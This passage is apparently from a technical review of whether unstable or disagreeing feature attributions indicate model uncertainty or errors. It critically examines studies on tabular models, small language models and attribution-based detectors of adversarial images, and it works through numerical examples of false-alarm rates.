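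They measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance across an ensemble. For logistic regression, the ensemble consisted of 20 models fitted to resampled data. Boosted trees have no equivalent that is quick to compute, so for these they used the uncertainty of a random forest trained on the same data. To measure explanation stability, they ranked the features by absolute score before and after altering the input and computed Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings. The alterations were random noise, missing values, and values swapped between inputs. For the neural network, they also used three adversarial attacks, which search for small changes that mislead the model.

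### Averages over noise levels

The paper's main correlations compare noise levels, not individual inputs. For each type and strength of alteration, Mikriukov and colleagues averaged uncertainty and stability over up to 100 inputs, then correlated the two sets of averages. Most correlations were below −0.6, which they count as strong, although swapped values and the small Ecoli dataset often gave weaker ones. On the leaf photographs, the correlation was exactly −1 for both integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

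These figures are weak evidence about individual inputs. Stronger noise raises average uncertainty and lowers average stability. If both averages change with every increase in noise, their rank correlation is −1, even if the most uncertain inputs at each noise level have the most stable explanations. There were also only seven strengths of each natural alteration and three or four of each attack. With three strengths, Spearman's coefficient can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, and chance alone produces −1 one time in six.

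In a second experiment, the researchers compared inputs by sorting the unaltered test inputs of Wine, Bean and Rice into three equal groups by the random forest's uncertainty. They drew 50 inputs from each group and made ten noisy copies of each input at each of three noise levels. On all three datasets and at every noise level, SHAP rankings were most stable in the low-uncertainty group, somewhat less stable in the middle group, and much less stable in the high-uncertainty group. This is the study's best evidence that explanations are unstable for inputs the model is uncertain about.

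Mikriukov and colleagues also measured what happens when a system explains only the less uncertain half of cases. The table gives the average $\tau$.

| Dataset | SHAP on a random forest, all cases | Less uncertain half | LIME on a neural network, all cases | Less uncertain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Bean | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

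Stability improved clearly on Bean and Rice. On Wine it improved a little with SHAP and got slightly worse with LIME. The researchers suggest that because quality ratings are subjective, the model is about equally uncertain about almost every wine, so uncertainty barely distinguishes one wine from another. The forest's figures fit this explanation, since the standard deviation of its uncertainty was half the mean on Wine but about one and a half times the mean on Bean and Rice.

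The improvements in this table probably overstate the differences between inputs. The cases were noisy copies of 500 inputs at ten noise levels, and the researchers measured uncertainty on these copies, so skipping the uncertain cases also skips many of the noisier ones.

### A regular model with unstable rankings

Even comparing individual inputs doesn't show that the model is irregular where it is uncertain. Suppose a bank's model computes the log-odds of default as $x_1 + x_2$. With an all-zeros reference input, the SHAP scores are $x_1$ and $x_2$. The model is perfectly regular because its slope is the same everywhere. Now suppose we take two applicants and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature.

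| | Applicant at (3, 1.5) | Applicant at (0.1, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | 98.9% | 53.7% |
| Largest possible variance of the probability across an ensemble | 0.011 | 0.249 |
| Noisy copies in which the features change order | Practically none | 40% |

The second row follows from the earlier formula for total uncertainty, which implies that the spread across models can't exceed $\bar p(1 - \bar p)$. An uncertainty score based on that spread will therefore tend to pick out applicants with predicted probabilities near 50%. These applicants can also have small attribution scores, which noise easily reorders, so uncertainty and unstable rankings can be linked without any irregularity. Comparing only inputs with the same predicted probability would help to rule this out and would test whether epistemic uncertainty predicts stability better than the model's confidence does.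 Mikriukov and colleagues report no such comparison.

The same example casts doubt on their claim that explanations of uncertain inputs are less faithful. When they replaced SHAP's top-ranked features with typical values, the log-odds shifted more for low-uncertainty inputs. In the example, setting the top feature to zero shifts the log-odds by 3 for the first applicant and by 0.1 for the second, although both attributions are exactly right.

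In another experiment, they added random features to the data and retrained the models. SHAP gave these features a larger share of the total score on uncertain inputs. If the models did rely on the random features there, SHAP's scores were accurate. The result would then support the premise better than the stability tests do, because it would show the models using patterns that don't exist. But shares have the same weakness as rankings. A random feature that adds 0.1 to both applicants' log-odds makes up 2% of the total score for the first applicant and 40% for the second.

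Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they kept the explained input fixed and reran SHAP with new samples of reference inputs. Feature rankings generally varied more for predictions between 40% and 60% than for predictions above 90% or below 10%. But on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, rankings varied more for the confident predictions with several types of model. They suggest that features next to each other in the ranking had nearly equal scores, so small fluctuations reordered them. The second applicant's features change order for the same reason.

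### Near the decision boundary

Breeden (2025), in *How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models*, argues that lenders should check whether a forecast is usable before trying to explain it. Critics object that LIME and SHAP are unstable near decision boundaries, but Breeden replies that forecasts are unreliable there too. If a forecast is too uncertain, the lender should fall back on a simpler model, such as a logistic regression, and need not explain the original forecast.

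The evidence comes from four mathematical functions with strong curves or kinks. Breeden computed two measures of uncertainty and several of instability at random points, and two pairs of measures were almost perfectly correlated. In the first pair, uncertainty is the standard deviation of the output when the input varies slightly, and instability is the size of the slope. The correlation was above 0.99 for all four functions, but it follows from the definitions. If the input noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then for small $\sigma$

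$$\mathrm{SD}(f) \approx \sigma\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$$

as Breeden's own derivation shows. Both quantities measure steepness. The function $f = 10x$ is ten times as "unstable" as $f = x$ on this measure, although the slope of each never changes.

In the second pair, uncertainty is the error of a linear model fitted around the point, and instability is how much the fitted slopes vary nearby. The two correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 once Breeden took the logarithm of the error. This shows that slopes vary more where a function is far from linear, but it doesn't connect either quantity to a lack of data, because Breeden defined the functions directly instead of training a model.

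Breeden also measured how often LIME-style explanations of nearby points shared top features, which is closer to what a loan applicant would notice. If uncertainty made the top features unstable, this overlap should fall as uncertainty rises. The overlap's correlations with the two uncertainty measures ranged from −0.19 to 0.30, and most were close to zero.

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) has a clearer example of boundary effects. It uses a function of two variables in which only the first matters, and a band of one class lies between two regions of the other. For points near the edge of the band, the first variable's LIME score depended heavily on how fast the weight given to altered copies of the point fell with distance, but for a point well inside a region, the score hardly changed. This variation resembles disagreement between methods, since methods also differ in the neighborhoods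 they use. But the function was known exactly, so a sharp boundary is enough to cause the variation, even when the data clearly determine where the boundary lies.

### Noisy data and scarce data

A bank would want instability to indicate epistemic uncertainty in particular. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* recommends withholding explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high and telling the user that the model lacks training data. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it recommends a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would reverse the decision. It reserves feature attributions for inputs where both kinds of uncertainty are low.

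The paper's evidence for withholding explanations is rejection curves and single examples. In one example, from a dataset of glass samples, the test sample with the highest epistemic uncertainty was an outlier in barium content and refractive index, the two features that SHAP ranked highest. This shows that the uncertainty score can find unusual inputs, but not that their attributions are unstable or wrong, since a model may well respond strongly to an unusual amount of barium.

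On ten small datasets, the researchers tested whether the instability of SHAP scores correlated with aleatoric uncertainty. They measured instability as the largest change in the scores, relative to the change in the input, among points close to each test input. Across three ways of estimating uncertainty, the 30 correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.68, and 27 were positive.

Removing the 30% of inputs with the most epistemic uncertainty raised the correlation from −0.31 to 0.52 for one estimate on a small wine dataset, but lowered it from 0.56 to 0.17 for another on a dataset of iris flowers. All these results come from a classifier that takes a vote among the seven nearest training examples. Its output jumps whenever a neighbor from another class enters or leaves the seven, which happens mostly where classes overlap, so the link may be weaker for smoother models. If the link holds elsewhere,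 a bank that finds an unstable attribution can't tell whether collecting more data would help.

### How uncertainty spreads into an attribution

The effect of noise on an attribution can also be calculated. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, start from the matrix $J$, which records how fast each attribution score changes with each feature. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature then gives the scores a covariance of approximately

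$$\mathrm{Cov}(\phi) \approx \sigma^2 J J^{\top}$$

For example, the gradient of $f = x^2$ is $2x$, whose derivative is $J = 2$, so noise in $x$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the gradient a standard deviation of 0.2.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared this formula with simulations for two neural networks, one that predicts the fuel economy of cars and one that recognizes handwritten digits. They averaged the results over ten inputs per dataset and found three patterns.

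| Response to small input noise | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Scores varied in proportion to the noise, as the formula predicts | Occlusion on both datasets; integrated gradients and gradient × input on cars |
| Scores did not vary at all | Gradient on cars |
| Scores kept varying by the same amount however small the noise became | Gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on digits |

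Both networks used ReLU units, which make a network's output linear within each of many small regions. The gradient is therefore constant within each region, which explains the second pattern. It would also be constant for a car unlike any in the training data, so a stable gradient is not evidence that the model has enough data. The third pattern disappeared when the researchers removed the ReLU units from the digit network. An attribution's stability can therefore depend on the network's design and the attribution method, even for the same input.

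They also added noise to the weights of each network's last layer, as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty. This time every method followed the formula on both datasets, so uncertainty about a model's weights carries over into its attributions. But the experiment couldn't show whether attributions vary more where data are scarce, because the researchers chose the amount of noise themselves and applied it equally to every weight.

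Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, came closer to testing this by retraining models on random subsets of the data. Using census records, they compared people whose predictions varied unusually widely across the models with everyone else. The variance of exact Shapley scores across the models was more than five times as high for the group with uncertain predictions. The variance of SmoothGrad scores was about the same in both groups.

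The Shapley result is partly arithmetic, because scores that add up to the output usually have to vary when the predictions do. Shaikhina and colleagues also conclude that uncertain inputs have less faithful explanations. On the census data, though, every method's explanations had almost no faithfulness in either group, averaging between −0.02 and 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Language models

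For text, the relationship between uncertainty and explanations depends on the dataset. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) tested five language models with fewer than a billion parameters, including BERT and GPT-2. They altered up to 95% of the words in each text by adding typing errors, substituting synonyms, blanking out words, or replacing letters with digits. They then scored the words with four gradient-based methods and measured plausibility, meaning how well the scores matched the words people had marked as important.

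The researchers expected explanations to be less plausible when the model was more uncertain. Among correctly classified texts, this was true only for film reviews, where the correlations between uncertainty and plausibility ranged from about 0 to −0.38. The correlations were positive for tweets (0.12 to 0.17) and for posts labeled for hate speech (0.10 to 0.45), so more uncertain predictions tended to have more plausible explanations in those datasets.

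Marjanović and colleagues suggest that models trained on noisy text get better at finding the important words when they are uncertain. But the tweet results may reflect the texts more than the models, since all 40 correlations, covering five models, four methods and two measures of uncertainty, fell within that narrow range. For example, if people had marked most of the words in the hardest tweets, even a random ranking would look plausible on them. Either way, these results don't contradict the findings on tabular data, because plausibility is different from stability.

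Another of their results better supports using instability as a warning. When digits replaced letters in the film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell steeply while its uncertainty barely rose. Attributions from three of the four methods were also less stable under this noise than under most other kinds. The researchers argue that unstable attributions could reveal problems when a model is overconfident. However, they compared kinds of noise and didn't test whether unstable attributions separate wrong predictions from right ones.

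Models that are better at language may simply have more stable explanations. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used leave-one-out deletion to find the word in each text that mattered most to the predicted class. They then altered the text and checked whether the same word still mattered most.

| Model | Top word changed, all cases | Top word changed, same prediction |
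|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 7.5% |

BERT's top word changed almost as often when its prediction stayed the same, so unstable explanations don't just reflect changed predictions. An alarm with a threshold suited to BERT would rarely go off for the larger models, whatever their error rates.

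Part of the difference may come from how Zhang and colleagues handled ties. If a model is so confident that deleting any single word leaves its probability unchanged, every word scores zero. Their rule then picks the leftmost word, so the explanation looks stable but contains no information.

### Stable disagreement and unstable agreement

None of these experiments tests whether different methods disagree more on uncertain inputs. Two earlier formulas show that explanations can be unstable without the methods disagreeing, and that methods can disagree when their explanations are stable. For the applicant at (0.1, 0.05), noise changes the order of the features in 40% of copies, but SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input give the same scores as one another on every copy. In the saturated model $\min(x_1, 1) + 0.5x_2$ at (3, 1), the gradient and integrated gradients rank the features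 in opposite orders, but small changes to the input don't change either ranking. A bank that monitors disagreement between methods would miss the unstable ranking in the first case and flag the stable rankings in the second.

### From an unstable explanation to a wrong prediction

Even if uncertain inputs tend to have unstable explanations, a bank would need to reason in the opposite direction, from an unstable explanation to an unreliable prediction. Mikriukov and colleagues' data can be used to check the first step, from an unstable explanation to an uncertain input. They called an explanation stable if its $\tau$ was at least 0.7. The precision and recall they report for SHAP on the random forest imply the following shares.

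| Dataset | Stable, less uncertain half | Stable, more uncertain half | Unstable explanations that came from the more uncertain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 74% | 55% | 63% |
| Bean | 99.6% | 63% | 99% |
| Rice | 100% | 75% | 100% |

On all three datasets, most explanations in the more uncertain half were stable. But on Bean and Rice, almost every unstable explanation came from that half, so instability was a good sign of above-average uncertainty. On Wine it was a weak one, because the share of unstable explanations from that half was closer to the 50% expected by chance.

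Most of the forest's predictions with above-average uncertainty were probably still right. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 0.92 on Bean and Rice, suggesting that roughly 8% of its predictions were wrong. Even if all the errors were in the more uncertain half, about five in six predictions in that half would be right.

As in the earlier hypothetical case, false alarms limit how much a flag can reveal. Suppose that a bank's model is wrong on 10% of applicants, and that a flag for unstable or conflicting attributions fires on 60% of the errors and 30% of the correct predictions. Out of 1,000 applicants:

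| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Correct prediction | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

An error is twice as likely as a correct prediction to be flagged, but only 60 of the 330 flagged predictions (18%) are wrong, so a reviewer who assumed that every flagged prediction was wrong would usually be mistaken. Among unflagged predictions, 6% are wrong. The flag still helps reviewers find errors, since reviewing the 330 flagged applicants would catch 60, while reviewing 330 at random would catch about 33.

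Reducing false alarms would raise the share of flagged predictions that are wrong more than catching more errors would. If the flag caught every error but still fired on 30% of correct predictions, 27% of flagged predictions would be wrong. If it still caught 60% of errors but fired on only 10% of correct predictions, 40% of flagged predictions would be wrong. Interactions, saturation and small gaps between scores raise the false-alarm rate because they all produce unstable or conflicting attributions for correct predictions. Experiments that only compare uncertainty with stability can't measure that rate because they don't record which predictions were wrong.

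## Detecting adversarial inputs from their attributions

Researchers who study adversarial inputs know which predictions are wrong, because they cause the errors themselves. An *adversarial input* is one that someone has altered slightly so that a model errs on it, often with high confidence. If $C(x)$ is the model's correct label for an input $x$, an altered copy $x'$ is adversarial when

$$C(x') \neq C(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(x, x') < \varepsilon$$

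where $\Delta$ measures the size of the alteration and $\varepsilon$ is a small limit on it.

Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a linear model tells cats from dogs using 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 in the log-odds of "cat". On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, moving every pixel by 0.05 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 to the log-odds. If the log-odds started at −2.5, they end at 2.5, and the model goes from 92% confidence in "dog" to 92% confidence in "cat".

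This makes adversarial inputs a favorable test case for attribution-based warnings. The model's confidence can fail to flag them, so another score could do better, and the unaltered original serves as a control. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) also conjectures that attacks tend to push inputs into unstable regions of the model, where attributions should be unusual too. But an attack doesn't necessarily make attribution methods disagree. The cat-and-dog model is linear, so SHAP and integrated gradients agree on both the original and altered images when they use the same reference input.

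The attacks in these studies differ mainly in how they search for a change to the input. FGSM takes one step along the gradient of the model's error, while BIM and PGD take many smaller steps. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) look for the smallest change that works.

### The spread of one method's scores

ML-LOO uses a single attribution method, leave-one-out, applied by blanking pixels instead of deleting words. Yang and colleagues noticed that these scores were more spread out for adversarial images than for ordinary ones, measuring the spread as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of an image's scores. They call this spread "feature disagreement", but it compares pixels' scores under one method rather than comparing methods.

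A wide spread of scores can just mean that the model is undecided. Each score is a fall in the predicted class's probability, and these falls are small when the probability starts near 1, because of saturation. The standard C&W attack is designed only to put the wrong class narrowly ahead, so its images tend to have low confidence and large scores. When Yang and colleagues varied the confidence of the adversarial images, the spread was much less effective at detecting them.

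Their full detector therefore also attributes the activity of neurons in the network's inner layers. They expected the middle layers to retain signs of uncertainty, because a confidently misclassified image starts out almost identical to its original and its activations must diverge from the original's somewhere in the network. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 adversarial images and their originals combines the spreads for each neuron.

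They tested ML-LOO on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of small color photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), using six attacks. The table gives some of the AUROC values for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random adversarial image above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The three other detectors look for unusual activations inside the network, and KD+BU also uses an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

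| Detector | C&W | PGD | FGSM | C&W, mixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 0.623 | 0.834 | 0.673 | 0.620 |
| LID | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.649 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.770 | 0.640 |
| ML-LOO | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.840 |

The last column matters most for the argument from disagreement because Yang and colleagues chose the attack's settings so that the adversarial images had about the same range of confidence as the originals. A detector using confidence alone should do little better than guessing on these images, yet ML-LOO reached 0.840. This is good evidence that attribution scores can contain information about errors that the model's confidence lacks, although the scores came from only one attribution method and the detector was trained on examples of the attack.

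A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most adversarial images when false alarms must be rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, ML-LOO detected only 25% of the mixed-confidence images. For standard C&W attacks on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.958, and it detected 88% of adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 10% but only 7% at a rate of 1%.

The detector's performance also depends on which attacks are in its training data. When it was trained on C&W images alone, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was above 0.98 for three other attacks but only 0.879 for PGD and 0.796 for FGSM.

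### Altering the most important features

Other detectors use an attribution to decide how to change the image, then check whether the model's label stays the same. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, also use only one attribution method, integrated gradients, to rank the pixels, and they black out the highest-ranked ones. They reason that an adversarial label depends on a few high-scoring pixels, so it should change more easily than a correct one.

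| Images | Share of pixels masked | Clean images that changed label | Adversarial images that changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20% | 19% | 53–72% |
| ImageNet, slight alterations | 0.4% | 33% | 71–97% |
| ImageNet, visible patches | 0.4% | 33% | 98–99.7% |

The ranges in the first two rows cover FGSM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool. The patches were printed-sticker designs that made the network classify images as a banana, a toaster or a baseball. They were easy to detect because most of the high-scoring pixels lay inside the patch.

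The false-alarm rate on ImageNet would make this detector hard to use. If one image in a hundred were adversarial and the detector caught 97% of those, only about 3% of the images it flagged would be adversarial. The study doesn't compare masking with another detector, or with masking the same number of randomly chosen pixels, so it is unclear how much the attribution contributes to detection.

Later in 2019, Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a replacement for the model's stated confidence. They point out that networks often assign high confidence to adversarial inputs, and that as networks became more accurate, their confidence became less well calibrated. Their metric makes many altered copies of an input by resetting features to the reference input. It picks feature $j$ with probability

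$$P_j = \frac{|\phi_j / x_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k / x_k|}$$

and the confidence score is the share of copies that keep the original label. The calculation needs no training data, retrained models or separate calibration set.

Dividing an attribution by $x_j$ estimates how steeply the output changes with that feature. This suits small changes better than complete removal. Suppose a model labels an applicant high-risk when $2x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 3. At (1, 4), the attributions are 2 and 4, so the ratios are 2 and 1. If each copy resets one feature to zero, chosen in proportion to these ratios, two thirds of the copies reset $x_1$ and keep the high-risk label, since the total is still 4. The other third reset $x_2$, which lowers the total to 2 and changes the label. The confidence score is 2/3, but choosing features in proportion to their attributions would give 1/3.

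Jha and colleagues report that the metric was low for adversarial images from MNIST and ImageNet, including images with patches. Like masking, it measures how the model's predictions respond to changes guided by one attribution, so the confidence for the same prediction could change with a different attribution method.

In *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) emphasize important regions instead of removing them. They compute a heatmap with Grad-CAM and overlay it on the image at a chosen strength. If this changes the predicted label, the detector flags the image. The detector uses only one attribution method, so the "inconsistency" is between the model's predictions for the original and overlaid images.

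They combined the heatmap with a simple change to the image, either subtracting the average brightness or swapping the red and blue channels. They mainly compared this with feature squeezing, which simplifies an image, for example by reducing its color depth, and checks whether the prediction changes. These are the results for a VGG16 network on ImageNet.

| Test | Clean images flagged | FGSM images caught | C&W images caught |
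|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap at 10% | 5.2% | 18.4% | 30.4% |
| Brightness change alone | 6.3% | 82.8% | 63.8% |
| Brightness change, heatmap at 10% | 6.3% | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| Brightness change, heatmap at 50% | 21.8% | 85.1% | 78.3% |
| Color swap alone | 5.2% | 70.7% | 53.6% |
| Color swap, heatmap at 10% | 5.7% | 69.5% | 47.8% |
| Feature squeezing | 21.4% | 50.6% | 91.5% |

Most of the detection came from the simple image changes. Adding a faint heatmap to the brightness change raised the detection rate for C&W images by six percentage points but did not raise it for FGSM images. Adding the heatmap to the color swap made the results slightly worse. At a false-alarm rate of about 21%, the combined detector was much better than feature squeezing on FGSM images but worse on C&W images.

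### Attributions under added noise

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, tested whether adversarial inputs respond differently to random noise than clean ones do. Their detector adds noise to an image and measures how much the network's raw class scores and the integrated gradients attribution change. It flags the image if either change is outside the range expected for clean images. The detector therefore measures the stability of the prediction and of a single method's attribution.

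The PASA paper tested the method against FGSM, BIM, PGD, C&W and a stronger version of PGD. It compared PASA with other detectors, including MagNet, which reconstructs an image with a network trained on clean images, and TWS, which adds noise like PASA but examines only the predicted probabilities. It also tested a simplified version of ML-LOO that used integrated gradients at the output layer and no adversarial training examples. The table shows AUROC averaged over the attacks.

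| Dataset and network | Feature squeezing | MagNet | TWS | Simplified ML-LOO | PASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

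PASA had the highest average on every set of photographs. It also scored 0.97 to 0.99 on records of network traffic, against 0.63 to 0.76 for the simplified ML-LOO. All these attacks limited the largest change to any one feature. When Bhusal and colleagues used a version of PGD that limited the total size of the change instead, PASA's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.59, though no other detector they tested did better.

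Instability is hard to use as a warning of adversarial input because the direction of the effect differs between datasets. Noise changed the attributions of adversarial images more than those of clean images on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On those last three datasets, a detector that flagged unstable attributions would therefore tend to flag clean images instead of adversarial ones.

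Bhusal and colleagues suggest that clean photographs lie near boundaries between classes, while adversarial ones lie in regions without training data, where noise has little effect on the output. This would contradict the premise that scarce data make a function irregular. The effect of noise also varied between attacks on the same network. For the weakest BIM attack on the ResNet trained on ImageNet, PASA's AUROC was 0.37, worse than guessing.

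PASA learns its thresholds from clean images alone, which should let it detect unseen attacks. But Bhusal and colleagues chose the noise level that best detected adversarial images, so the design did rely on some knowledge of attacks.

Bhusal and colleagues also tested the two parts of PASA separately. On CIFAR-10, the change in attributions alone did almost as well as the full detector for the ResNet, but for the VGG network the change in class scores worked better than the change in attributions. On ImageNet, the combination clearly beat either part. Adding attributions therefore sometimes improved detection over class scores alone, even though their derivation for a single-layer network concludes that the two changes are proportional. Measuring both would be redundant if that were exactly true of deeper networks.

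### Several methods at once

*ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to using method disagreement. It explains each image with several attribution methods, some based on gradients and others that pass the prediction score backwards through the network. For every combination of class and method, it trains a separate detector to recognize normal attributions. If a network labels an image "shirt", ExAD checks each method's attribution against that method's usual attributions for shirts, and flags the image if any looks abnormal.

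This rule compares each attribution with what is normal for its own method and class, not with the other methods' attributions. If two methods highlighted entirely different parts of an image, ExAD would not flag it as long as each attribution was normal. It would flag an image if every method highlighted the same unusual region. ExAD's success therefore doesn't show that disagreement between methods is a useful signal.

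Vardhan and colleagues tested ExAD against six attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. It caught over 98% of adversarial images and falsely flagged fewer than 1.1% of clean ones. At those rates, if one image in a hundred were adversarial, about half of the flagged images would be false alarms. Keeping the false-alarm rate this low is harder with several methods, because each adds its own false alarms. Five independent detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would together flag 4.9% of clean images.

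*Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) describes a similar system, with one sub-detector for each attribution method, and compares the combined system with each sub-detector on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. This comparison can show whether extra methods help, but the combination could do better just because different methods catch different attacks. Showing that disagreement itself helps would require a detector that scores the differences between methods and outperforms one that uses only their separate scores.

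Attribution-based detectors do worse against attackers who know about them. ExAD's average detection rate fell to about 88%, and PASA's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.98 to 0.69.

### A re-test from 2025

Reported detection rates can also depend heavily on a detector's settings. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-tested AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition. AmI finds the neurons associated with features such as eyes and noses, strengthens them, weakens the others, and flags a face if the altered network identifies it as someone else. It doesn't compare attribution methods.

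The original study reported detection rates of 85 to 98% across six attacks. Ma and Ye got only 19 to 66% with the default settings. They could reproduce the original rates exactly, but only by changing one setting from its default of 60 to a value from 8 to 19, chosen separately for each attack. Someone running the detector could not tune it this way because they would not know which attack to prepare for. Results also varied with the operating system and the software used to run the network.

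Ma and Ye criticize the original evaluation for testing only adversarial images, so it could not measure false alarms. In their own data, with the setting at 5, AmI caught all 1,320 altered images that had fooled the network, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 (92%) that the network had still identified correctly. Flagging 92% of images at random would have caught about 92% of the adversarial ones.

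### What carries over to unaltered inputs

In the mixed-confidence test, ML-LOO separated right from wrong predictions when confidence could not, which gives some reason to expect that attributions could also help find ordinary errors. But Yang and colleagues and Bhusal and colleagues tested only images that the network had classified correctly and altered copies of those images. A detector could therefore miss every error on unaltered images without lowering its score.

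Ordinary errors may also lack the signs that these detectors look for. An attack slightly changes an input that the network labels correctly, so another small change can often restore the right label. But if the network mistakes a dog for a wolf because the dog looks like one, the wrong label may persist under masking and noise, and the attributions may be normal for a wolf. The earlier linear model that predicted 30 instead of 3 is a more extreme case, since a little noise barely changes its prediction or attributions.

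## Flagging ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs

To test whether disagreement between attribution methods reveals mistakes that the model's confidence does not, a researcher needs unaltered inputs with known answers. The researcher would explain each prediction with at least two methods, score how much the explanations disagree, and check whether the score separates wrong predictions from right ones better than confidence does.

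No published study appears to report this test. Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* that they knew of no earlier work on whether disagreement between explanations predicts diagnostic errors, and their own experiment measures something slightly different. There is therefore almost no direct evidence for or against the premise that divergence adds information beyond the model's confidence.

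### Disagreement without a record of errors

*ConsensusXAI* analyzes correct and incorrect predictions separately, but it compares one method's explanations of different images rather than explanations from different methods. It sorts heatmaps for retinal scans of the same class into clusters with similar patterns, then merges the clusters into a consensus map. For correct predictions, the maps were clearest with six clusters for one network and eight for the other, compared with two for both networks when predictions were incorrect. This could mean that explanations of errors vary less, or just that there were fewer errors to cluster. The comparison can't flag a new scan because separating correct from incorrect predictions requires the true labels.

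In *I Choose You*, Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing redundant features before training would make SHAP and LIME agree more on models that detect network attacks. They counted how many of the top five features the two methods shared with the same sign, and how many matched in order before the first mismatch. The effect was mixed on real network traffic.

Their simulations are more relevant to errors. When the data contained many informative features, keeping ten at random gave the highest ordered agreement of any approach, but much lower accuracy than choosing ten with a standard selection method. Every approach kept ten features, so chance overlap can't explain the difference. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a random choice may leave one strong feature among weak ones, so both attribution methods rank it first. If so, the lack of other strong features both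 raised agreement and lowered accuracy. These results compare whole models, though, so disagreement could still identify the errors within each one.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, mapped where methods disagree on images of blood cells, some infected with malaria. They rescaled two heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, took the absolute difference $D$ at each pixel, and marked the pixels where

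$$D > \mu + \sigma$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of $D$ over that image. Halving every difference would leave the marked pixels unchanged. The maps therefore show where two methods disagree but not how much, so counting the marked pixels would be a poor way to rank images by disagreement.

Two coarse heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, disagreed over whole regions, near the parasite's edge for EfficientNet and inside the parasite for ResNet-18. Integrated gradients and SHAP disagreed on scattered pixels. Kanamugire and Djoumessi write that these patterns appear "independently of prediction correctness", which would be evidence against using them to find errors, but they give no comparison of correct and incorrect predictions.

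They did measure how confidence responds to poor images, and conclude that it falls before accuracy does, which would make it a practical signal for human review. This was true under mild salt-and-pepper noise, where EfficientNet's average confidence dropped from 97% to 87% while it still classified every test image correctly. But under the strongest Gaussian noise, a vision transformer classified only 57% of images correctly, with an average confidence of 83%. A second warning score that worked in such conditions could be valuable.

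Kathirgamanathan and colleagues propose treating conflict between explanations as a reason to investigate. Their interface shows attributions alongside how often the random forest's decision rules use each range of a feature's values. On German Credit, the attribution methods agreed about whether having other installment plans raised the risk, but the rules indicated the opposite. They advise caution about that feature but note that a feature can appear in many rules and still have little effect on predictions, so such a conflict may be harmless.

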